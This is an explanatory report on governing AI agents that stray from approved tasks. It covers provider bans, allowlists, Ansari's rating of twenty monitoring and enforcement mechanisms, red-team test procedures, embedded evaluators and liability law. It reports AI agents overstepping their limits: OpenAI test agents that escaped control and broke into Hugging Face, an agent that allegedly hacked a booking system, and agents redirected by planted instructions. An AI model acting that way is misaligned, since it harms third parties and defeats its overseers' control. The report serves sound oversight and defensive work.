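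Repeatedly cutting off a group can take years. In a case against a Chinese espionage group that began in December 2021, a court-appointed monitor helped Microsoft seize the group's new infrastructure as it appeared, and stayed until June 2025. Arrests can lead to penalties that offenders can't escape by opening a new account. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of a group that sold phishing kits to two to three years in prison, some 15 months after Microsoft seized 240 of the group's domains. A provider that only bans accounts, without helping the police, gives up the chance of such penalties.

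A provider can also use what it learns from banned accounts against later attackers. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners. Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts led Anthropic to update its classifiers to look for the behaviour of the most dangerous attackers. Anthropic has also used outside information, first from public reporting and then from private exchanges with other organisations, to find many accounts belonging to North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences.

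When providers share warnings about an attacker, it is riskier for the attacker to move to another provider while keeping the same servers and email addresses. Sharing helps less if the attacker changes those too, and it is unclear how often one provider's warning has helped another find an attacker who had moved.

Collecting information can conflict with stopping the harm. A provider that watches an offender for another week may find more of the offender's accounts, but an offender working at the hacktivist's pace would break into three or four more organisations in that time. Anthropic limited this harm in the espionage case by banning accounts while it was still investigating. A provider can also block the harmful requests and leave the account open, which protects victims during the investigation, although a competent attacker will soon notice the refusals.

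On balance, the evidence favours banning quickly even when the attacker is likely to return. The hacktivist carried out at least 14 break-ins during a month of using stolen keys, and an interruption of even a few days would probably have prevented one or two of them. The case for a quick ban is weaker when there is little evidence of abuse, because a mistaken ban harms an honest business far more than a justified ban harms a thief who has another key.

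## Comparing the mechanisms and testing whether they hold

The table rates six mechanisms against the four ways an agent leaves its approved task, since a mechanism that works against one may not work against another. For example, a provider that bans offenders quickly can still miss a planted instruction, and a deployer's strict allowlist won't stop a thief who has copied the deployer's API key. The ratings are for a setup in which the provider runs the model and the deployer runs the harness. A "strong" mechanism usually prevents the harm, a "partial" one prevents or shortens some of it, and a "weak" one does little.

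| Mechanism | The customer lies | Someone else uses the account | An outsider redirects the agent | The agent strays by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Weak: a liar accepts the rules and breaks them | Weak: the thief never agreed to anything | Weak: the outsider is not a customer | Partial: it can require safeguards, but the provider can't see whether they exist |
| Verified access | Partial: it exposes false identities, not false claims about one job | Partial: hardware keys and short-lived credentials limit theft | Weak: the customer is genuine | Weak: a vetted firm's agent strays like any other |
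| Action allowlist | Weak: the liar writes the list | Weak: the thief uses another harness | Strong: it refuses unlisted targets whatever the model has read | Strong: likewise, though harm to listed targets remains |
| Rate limit | Partial: it slows mass deception, not a single break-in | Partial: it caps one key, not thousands of accounts | Weak: one tool call can do the damage | Partial: it stops endless repetition, not one deletion |
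| Call logs | Partial: patterns reveal the purpose, often late | Partial: behaviour changes, but a new client looks similar | Partial: the planted text is in the log, usually found afterwards | Partial: the steps are there if somebody looks |
| Ban | Partial: it works until the offender opens another account | Partial: revoking the key stops thief and owner alike | Weak: it punishes the victim | Weak: it comes after the harm and hits an honest customer |

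Only the allowlist is rated "strong", and the deployer writes it. An honest security firm can therefore protect itself well against planted instructions and a straying agent, but a provider has only partial measures against a dishonest firm.

Several partial measures can add up to a good one if they make different mistakes, as the two stages of classifier that screen logs do. But a criminal group that can stockpile verified accounts is probably also good at looking ordinary in the logs.

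### Ansari's feasibility study

In September 2026, Ansari made a broader comparison of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven enforce. Fifteen of the twenty already have a technical basis in commercial use. Two need two or three years of further integration, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is only an idea.

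Ansari then rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of four roles and three levels of capability. The roles are the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it or builds it into a product, the user who sends requests, and the fine-tuner who retrains it. States are at the top level of capability. The last four columns count the ratings.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
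|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | | | | |
| Token counts for each request | In use | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Classifying work by the parts of the model it activates | 2–3 years | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Separate counts of cached and reasoning tokens | In use | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Records of the region that served a request | In use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Account identity and request tracing | In use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
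| Energy and cost of each request | Idea only | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Verification** | | | | | |
| Proof that the model ran in sealed hardware | 2–3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Mathematical proof of which model gave an answer | 5–10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Hardware certificate for each answer | 5–10 years | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Signed tool calls | In use | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Reports of capability tests | In use | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
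| Records of retrieved sources | In use | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Readable model reasoning | In use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Enforcement** | | | | | |
| Access control by customer | In use | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Output filters | In use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Limits on where the model runs | In use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rate limits | In use | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Rules on agents' actions | In use | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool permissions and sandboxes | In use | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
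| Suspension and shutdown | In use | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 240 ratings, 86 are "not applicable", mostly because developers and fine-tuners do their work before anyone uses the model. Mechanisms are rated "adequate" in 38 of the remaining 154 cases, or about a quarter.

Users are the easiest to restrict. Of the twenty mechanisms, thirteen are adequate against a user of low capability, six against a user of medium capability and three against a state. Nine are adequate against a deployer of low capability, two against a deployer of medium capability and none against a state-level deployer. Seventeen are inadequate against a state-level deployer, and the other three (signed tool calls, proof of sealed hardware and rate limits) are rated "partial".

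This is because a state can run the model on its own computers, where the provider can't filter, log or suspend its use. Anthropic was largely in this position with Claude Gov. In this scheme, a state that buys ordinary access counts as a user, and the provider keeps more control over it.

The scores can make a mechanism look more protective than it is. Signed tool calls score best because the signature is hard to forge, but a signature shows only which model made a call and that nobody altered it. The call that the shop's tester used to copy every customer's orders could have carried a valid signature. Rate limits have no "inadequate" rating, yet Alibaba got around them by using thousands of accounts. Ansari rated output filters and readable reasoning mostly by the most protective version on the market, since a regulator could require that version, but attackers can choose the least protective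 one, as Zhipu's researchers did when they gave up on Fable.

One author made all the published ratings. A second rater independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed on five. Ansari reports the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Ansari had chosen the partial-credit version in advance, but warns against relying on either figure with so few mechanisms.

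The two disagreements were over signed tool calls and readable reasoning, which the second rater considered one step less ready. By the second rater's ratings, thirteen mechanisms are in commercial use rather than fifteen. The check did not cover the ratings against adversaries, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's judgement alone. The argument for that finding is simple enough to hold without the numbers, but a difference of one or two "adequate" ratings between mechanisms means little.

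### A test procedure

Ratings like these can tell a provider where to look for weaknesses, but not how often its own controls fail. To find that out, the provider or an outside auditor has to try to break them. For the shop's security test, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Fix the forbidden outcomes.** "The agent behaves unsafely" is too vague. "The agent contacts a machine other than `shop-web` or `shop-orders`" and "the agent obtains more than one customer's record" are clear, and the servers' own records can settle whether either happened.
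2. **Build a safe copy.** The orders belong to invented customers, and a machine that the auditor owns stands in for the payment company's. The auditor checks that the copy has no route to the internet.
3. **Try all four ways out.** Authorised testers pose as a firm with a made-up client, use a colleague's key with permission, plant an instruction in a page, and give an honest agent a job that it can't finish within the rules. A few managers know the schedule and can stop the test. The staff who review alerts do not know it.
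4. **Run honest work alongside.** Genuine security testers do ordinary jobs under the same controls.
5. **Count three things.** These are the share of attempts that reach a forbidden outcome, the time from the first forbidden act to its detection, and the share of honest jobs that the controls block.
6. **Repeat after every change.** A new model, tool, filter or harness can open a gap. The auditor keeps some attempts secret so that nobody can tune the controls to pass them.

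The provider should also record the time from detection to cut-off. The figures must include undetected attempts. If reviewers find six of ten attempts within an hour and never find the other four, the average detection time for the six is under an hour, even though the provider missed 40% of all attempts.

The number of honest jobs a filter blocks matters as much as the number of attacks it lets through, because a provider can stop every attack by refusing every request. Suppose one filter lets through 2 attacks out of 50 and blocks 1 honest job out of 50, while a stricter filter lets through no attacks and blocks 10 honest jobs out of 50. If the filters were equally good at stopping attacks, both misses would still come from the first filter about one time in four. If they were equally likely to block honest jobs, a gap as large as 1 versus 10 would arise by chance only about once in 250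 comparisons. The stricter filter therefore almost certainly blocks more honest jobs, but its better record against attacks may be luck.

### What fifty clean trials prove

Suppose testers make 50 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. So the test can establish, at 95% confidence, only that the controls fail less than about 6% of the time.

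If a control fails 5.8% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly get through at least once. A control that fails once in 100 attempts would pass the 50-trial test about 60% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Even these figures apply only if the trials resemble what the agent will meet in use. A fixed allowlist gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request, so sending that request fifty times proves no more than sending it once. Models do vary from run to run, but the test conditions matter for them too. In Anthropic's replays of the break-ins, a reminder of the scope worked much less often once a few turns had passed, and a test of short jobs would miss that difference.

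### Why ban counts mislead

Providers often report how many accounts they have banned because the number is easy to produce, but it depends heavily on how offenders organise their work. A provider that banned every account in the Moonshot and Zhipu campaigns would record nearly twenty times as many bans for Moonshot as for Zhipu, even though Moonshot sent less than half as many requests.

A rising number of bans could mean better detection, more misuse, or a lower standard of evidence. The count includes honest customers banned by mistake and, like Anthropic's study of banned accounts, omits offenders the provider never found. If one provider bans 1,000 of 1,200 abusive accounts and another bans 5,000 of 50,000, the second has five times as many bans but has caught a far smaller share of the abusive accounts. Nobody knows the total in real traffic, but an auditor running a test knows how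 many attempts they made and can calculate what share the provider caught. For real cases, a provider could report how long offenders were active before it cut them off, how many victims they reached, and how many customers won their appeals.

### Who can check from outside

Ansari rates voluntary self-regulation the weakest of four settings for these mechanisms, partly because a company that tests itself can choose which results to publish. Proofs about hardware and models also mean little without an independent body to verify them, and companies that set their own rules have no such body.

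Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

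METR had fewer rights under the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on an internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

With more access, METR saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic let METR disclose the removal and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

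A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the missing material. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not supply it and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in some places, though they at least know which places those are.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research gives its own account in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as does Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

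| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as the work goes on, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
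| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a later test of OpenAI's monitoring is agreed in outline | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only, with possible redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version |

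Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the programme falls well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them. Transluce itself says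 its access is not comparable to an employee's.

For customers' agents, what these assessments examine matters more than how much access the assessors get. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and METR's report on Anthropic was about the pace of research. Neither measures how often a security firm's agent reaches a stranger's server, how long a stolen key keeps working, or how many honest testers lose their accounts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how it responds to an alarm. This is also true of customers' agents, so an assessor checking them would need to see alerts, bans and appeals.

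Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that others could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, which has no settled measurements. Restrictions on customers' agents are easier to test. For example, "No request leaves this sandbox for an unlisted server" is a claim that more than one assessor can check. A provider could publish a list of such claims, with the number of trials run for each and the failures found, without revealing how it trains its models.

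## Who answers when the restrictions fail

Suppose the security firm's agent gets into the payment company's server and corrupts its records, and the company spends $1 million repairing the damage. The company never agreed to a test. It could try to recover the money from the firm, the shop or the provider, but which of them, if any, is liable depends on why the agent was on the server.

### What the contracts settle

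The provider's usage policy hardly helps the payment company. A contract ordinarily creates rights only between its parties, and the payment company has no contract with the provider. An outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to allow it, and companies often add a sentence to rule this out. Anthropic's policy makes the firm responsible for its agents, but that only lets Anthropic close the firm's account or claim for its own losses.

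For the same reason, the provider can't defeat the payment company's claim by showing that its customer had promised to accept liability. If the provider loses, it has to pay and then try to recover the money from the customer. That may be impossible if the customer is small and uninsured.

Contracts matter more between the companies that signed them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argues in a model state law that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto deployers, who can do little to test or safeguard the model. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that terms of service may also require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap damages. If the firm pays $3,000 a month and its contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, the firm can recover at most $36,000 for a provider's mistake that cost it $1 million,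 but the cap doesn't bind the payment company.

The policy can still serve as evidence. If the provider's rules required a safeguard and the firm left it out, the firm will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

### Four failures under four kinds of law

Without a contract, the payment company has to rely on general law. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Agency law determines when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The table applies these rules to four ways the agent might have reached the server. It outlines American law, and details vary by state.

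| What went wrong | Contract | Negligence | Agency law | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm lied about having permission | The provider can claim its own losses from the firm | The provider may be liable if it had reason to suspect the firm | The shop hired nobody, so it does not answer for the firm | Weak claim: the model did what its customer asked |
| A thief used the firm's key | The firm may owe the provider for the thief's use | The firm if it was careless with the key; the provider if it ignored clear signs | The thief acted for neither company | Possible if the keys lacked ordinary protections |
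| The agent strayed | The shop and the firm follow their own agreement | The firm if it left out ordinary limits; the shop if it listed the wrong machine | The firm answers for its staff; the shop may answer for what it ordered | Possible against the provider or whoever built the agent |
| The provider left its sandbox open | The firm can claim from the provider, usually up to a cap | The provider, perhaps with a contractor | The provider answers for its staff | Possible if a court treats the hosted service as a product |

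The software is not anybody's legal agent, because it cannot own property or pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the company offering the AI service is the only plausible legal agent and should be fully responsible for what the software does. In the shop's case, that would be the security firm. Some legal scholars would go further and place legal duties on the software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* prefers this to asking whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law, because AI agents may think and act very differently from people. But the payment company would still need a person or business to pay it.

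If the firm lied about the shop's consent, the payment company has a strong claim against the firm and usually against the individual tester too. Collecting the money may be harder. The provider can afford to pay, but courts are reluctant to blame a supplier for a customer's deliberate crime unless the supplier had reason to expect it. Verified access could strengthen the claim against the provider. If the provider required client references but approved the firm without reading them, the payment company can point to a specific mistake. Skipping checks is no safer, since a jury might think it careless to sell a powerful hacking model to anyone who asks.

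When a key is stolen, the dispute is mostly about which honest company was careless. A firm that left its key in a public file would be in a weak position, as would a provider whose systems had been flagging the key for weeks. Anthropic has introduced keys that expire within seven days, and a claimant could cite them against other providers as proof that a safer design is practical.

When the agent strays, who bears the loss depends on what reasonable care required. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under it, a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an allowlist costs $1,000 to set up, and without it the agent has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $10,000, so the firm should set up the allowlist.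 If the allowlist reduces the chance to one in 10,000, the remaining expected loss is $100, and the firm need not spend another $1,000 on a second safeguard. If the agent still strays, nobody was negligent, and the payment company bears the whole loss.

A user may also be responsible for an agent that misbehaves. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The man hadn't asked it to hack anything, and someone who had never heard of agents doing this could hardly have foreseen it. That excuse will weaken as such cases become better known.

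The provider is most exposed to liability when it hosts the agent and leaves the sandbox open. Even then, American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful, according to Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios. The payment company would have to show that the provider was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, another law professor, argues that a court can sometimes infer fault without examining the model, just as it could if a driverless car ran a red light. An agent inside a stranger's database may be a similar case, but its presence there doesn't show whether the provider or the deployer let it in.

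Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Many American states restrict negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, and it is not always clear whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The payment company could sue under anti-hacking laws, but these generally require the defendant to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, which fits the firm that lied much better than the firm whose agent strayed.

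### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from defending themselves by saying that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to the provider, the deployer and the user. If the payment company sues in California, the firm can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to go to that server.

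AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, and it leaves other defences in place. A defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly to blame. The firm and the provider may therefore still blame each other, the firm citing a defect in the model and the provider citing the firm's open sandbox.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and wants a court to forbid the company from accessing others' computers without permission, whether directly or through agents. LASST isn't seeking damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

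LASST faces two difficulties. First, it has to show that it was injured, although the agents attacked Hugging Face, which has not sued. It says it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. Second, the computer crime law requires knowing access, so LASST has to show that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, and a ban on blaming the AI doesn't prove that. LASST therefore stresses the events before the attack. According to its complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim as being that OpenAI failed to rein in agents it knew were "running amok".

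On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and of misleading the public about its testing. He doesn't have to show that the state itself was hacked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state calls the attack foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

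The state wants fines of $2,500 per violation. Counting each of the 80 incidents once would bring the total to about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the court could count each misled person instead. The order to change OpenAI's practices and the demand that it give up profits could matter more.

Neither case will show how to divide liability between a provider and its customer, because OpenAI filled both roles in its own tests.

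### What courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled yet on who pays for damage done by an agent that acted outside its restrictions. The closest decisions concern simpler systems or different questions.

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and, without needing any special AI law, held the airline, which had deployed the chatbot, responsible for everything on its website.

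A supplier may also be liable for decisions that its customers hand over to its software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. She found it plausible that Workday was acting as the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling was preliminary and made under anti-discrimination laws. Workday also sold a finished screening service, which put it closer to the hiring decision than a provider that supplies only a general model.

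In Amazon's case against Perplexity, however, the appeals court treated the shopping assistant as the user's tool, which protected Perplexity, for now, from an anti-hacking claim. The same reasoning could leave a user more exposed to liability if the tool breaks into a computer system.

### Compensation under European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. If several companies are liable, the person can claim full compensation from any one of them.

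The directive also helps claimants who cannot see how a system works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The payment company could not claim under the directive, however, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for business, and lost or corrupted private data. The shop's customers would probably fail too, because the agent copied their order histories but did not destroy or corrupt them. They may have claims under Europe's data protection law instead.

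The directive would be far more useful to a packer injured by the warehouse robot arm described earlier. The packer could sue the arm's manufacturer, and perhaps the provider as the maker of a defective component, without showing which of them was careless.

The Commission had also proposed a directive for claims based on fault. Under it, courts would in some cases have presumed that a company's breach of AI rules caused the harm, and they could have ordered disclosure of data about the system. According to the website AI Standard of Care, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement among member states, and it withdrew the proposal that year. A business such as the payment company therefore has to prove negligence under national law.

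### Duties and investigations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives regulators powers over AI companies but does not itself compensate victims. It divides duties between those who make models and those who build or use systems based on them. The maker of a general-purpose model must document it and give the businesses that build on it the information they need. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

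Under the Act, a company that sells an agent under its own name is also a "provider", but of an AI system rather than a model. Whether the stricter rules for systems apply depends on the system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while one that tests a shop's website probably isn't. High-risk systems must log their operation automatically, and the system's provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The deployer must also follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the system. The high-risk rules are not yet in force.

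Six months is much longer than the 30 days that AI companies commonly keep call logs. But the rule covers the system's logs, so it would not necessarily require Anthropic or OpenAI to keep every request a recruitment agent sends to a model.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce model makers' duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes to it or restrict its sale. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first major use of these powers concerns the incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

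*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the answers.

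Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during testing. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials outside a laboratory. The servers were real, but nobody had planned for these agents to leave their test environments. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. That argument is stronger if the companies' duty to assess risks covers a model's development as well as its sale.

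If the Commission lost, there would be a serious gap, because the most capable models are often unreleased and may have their safeguards switched off. The gap would matter less for customers' agents, which run on models already on the market.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits what happened to Hugging Face. A company whose misdirected agent copied a stranger's data might therefore argue that it had nothing to report under the Act.

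### Proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to assign liability, but none has become law. The newest is in the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would suit the payment company well if the firm's agent had strayed, but it suits the case of the lying firm less well, because that firm intended the attack. Planted instructions fall in between, because the attacker intended the result but neither the developer nor its customer did.

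The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and create emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, so California could keep AB 316. By contrast, a Senate draft from September combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

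Earlier proposals differ on when developers would be liable. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would make them liable for defective design and failure to warn, among other things, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. For most design claims, the victim would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided foreseeable harm, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and evaluated their models, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable for how they used those models, VentureBeat reported. The Future of Life Institute has drafted two bills for states to adopt. One is a product liability bill that would treat the most advanced models as products, and the other would impose strict liability for catastrophes.

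| Proposal | Who would answer | When |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | A defect causes harm; design claims usually require a safer alternative |
| RISE Act | The professional who used the AI | The professional falls short of existing duties; the developer keeps its shield if it disclosed enough |
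| Future of Life Institute, products | Developer, possibly with others in the chain | A defective model causes harm, unless a third party substantially altered it |
| Future of Life Institute, catastrophes | Developer | The model causes a catastrophe, whether or not anyone was careless |

### Who should pay

The best argument for making the provider pay is that it can correct a model's dangerous behavior for every customer at once. The provider also has the most information. In its summary of its strict liability bill, the Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the design, training and safety choices are "locked inside" a few companies. Unlike negligence law, strict liability would also compensate the payment company when everyone had been careful.

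Critics object that strict liability would inhibit innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues in reply that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good answer if developers are also paid for most of the good they do. But in security testing, much of the benefit goes to people who pay the provider nothing, such as shoppers whose data stays safe. A provider that bore every loss but received only part of the benefit might stop serving security testers or accept only large firms, which would exclude even more small testers.

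A provider also can't see the shop's consent or the firm's network rules. This is the main argument for making the deployer pay for an agent's mistakes. The firm chooses the job, the tools and the targets, and it writes the allowlist, which is the most effective protection against a straying agent. If the provider paid for every mistake, the firm would have less reason to write the allowlist carefully.

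But a ten-person firm may not have $1 million, and it can't retrain a model that ignores its instructions. Shielding the provider in return for disclosure only partly solves this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo of the nonprofit AI Futures Project, which advised on the RISE Act and tentatively endorsed it, pointed out that a developer could choose to accept liability and keep its specifications secret.

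A court can also hold both the firm and the provider liable. Suppose it finds the firm 80% responsible for the $1 million loss and the provider 20%, and the firm is bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the payment company gets $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the payment company can collect the full $1 million from the provider, whose $800,000 claim against the firm is then worthless. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would authorise joint and several liability. This protects victims, but a provider that was only slightly at fault may have to pay for harm that was mostly its customer's fault.

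It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The deployer should answer first for the scope of the job and the sandbox it built. The provider should answer first for its hosted sandboxes, its key security and any dangerous tendencies it knew about but did not fix or disclose. In case a deployer goes bankrupt, providers could require insurance before granting access to their offensive security tiers. Insurers would then have a reason to ask about allowlists, which providers cannot inspect. The requirement would raise costs for small firms, though probably by less than excluding them would.

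### Whether monitoring creates liability

A provider that monitors its customers closely may learn of a danger and then face blame for not stopping it. The current lawsuits give this worry some support. LASST's complaint draws heavily on OpenAI's own technical report and a METR study, and Bonta's relies on OpenAI's count of its incidents. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, though that case involves a chatbot user rather than an agent.

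Internet companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on its service that it had not reviewed and had no reason to know about. Four years later, a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened users' posts. The two rulings gave companies a reason not to review what users posted. Congress removed this penalty for screening in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. No comparable law clearly protects a provider that monitors customers' agents.

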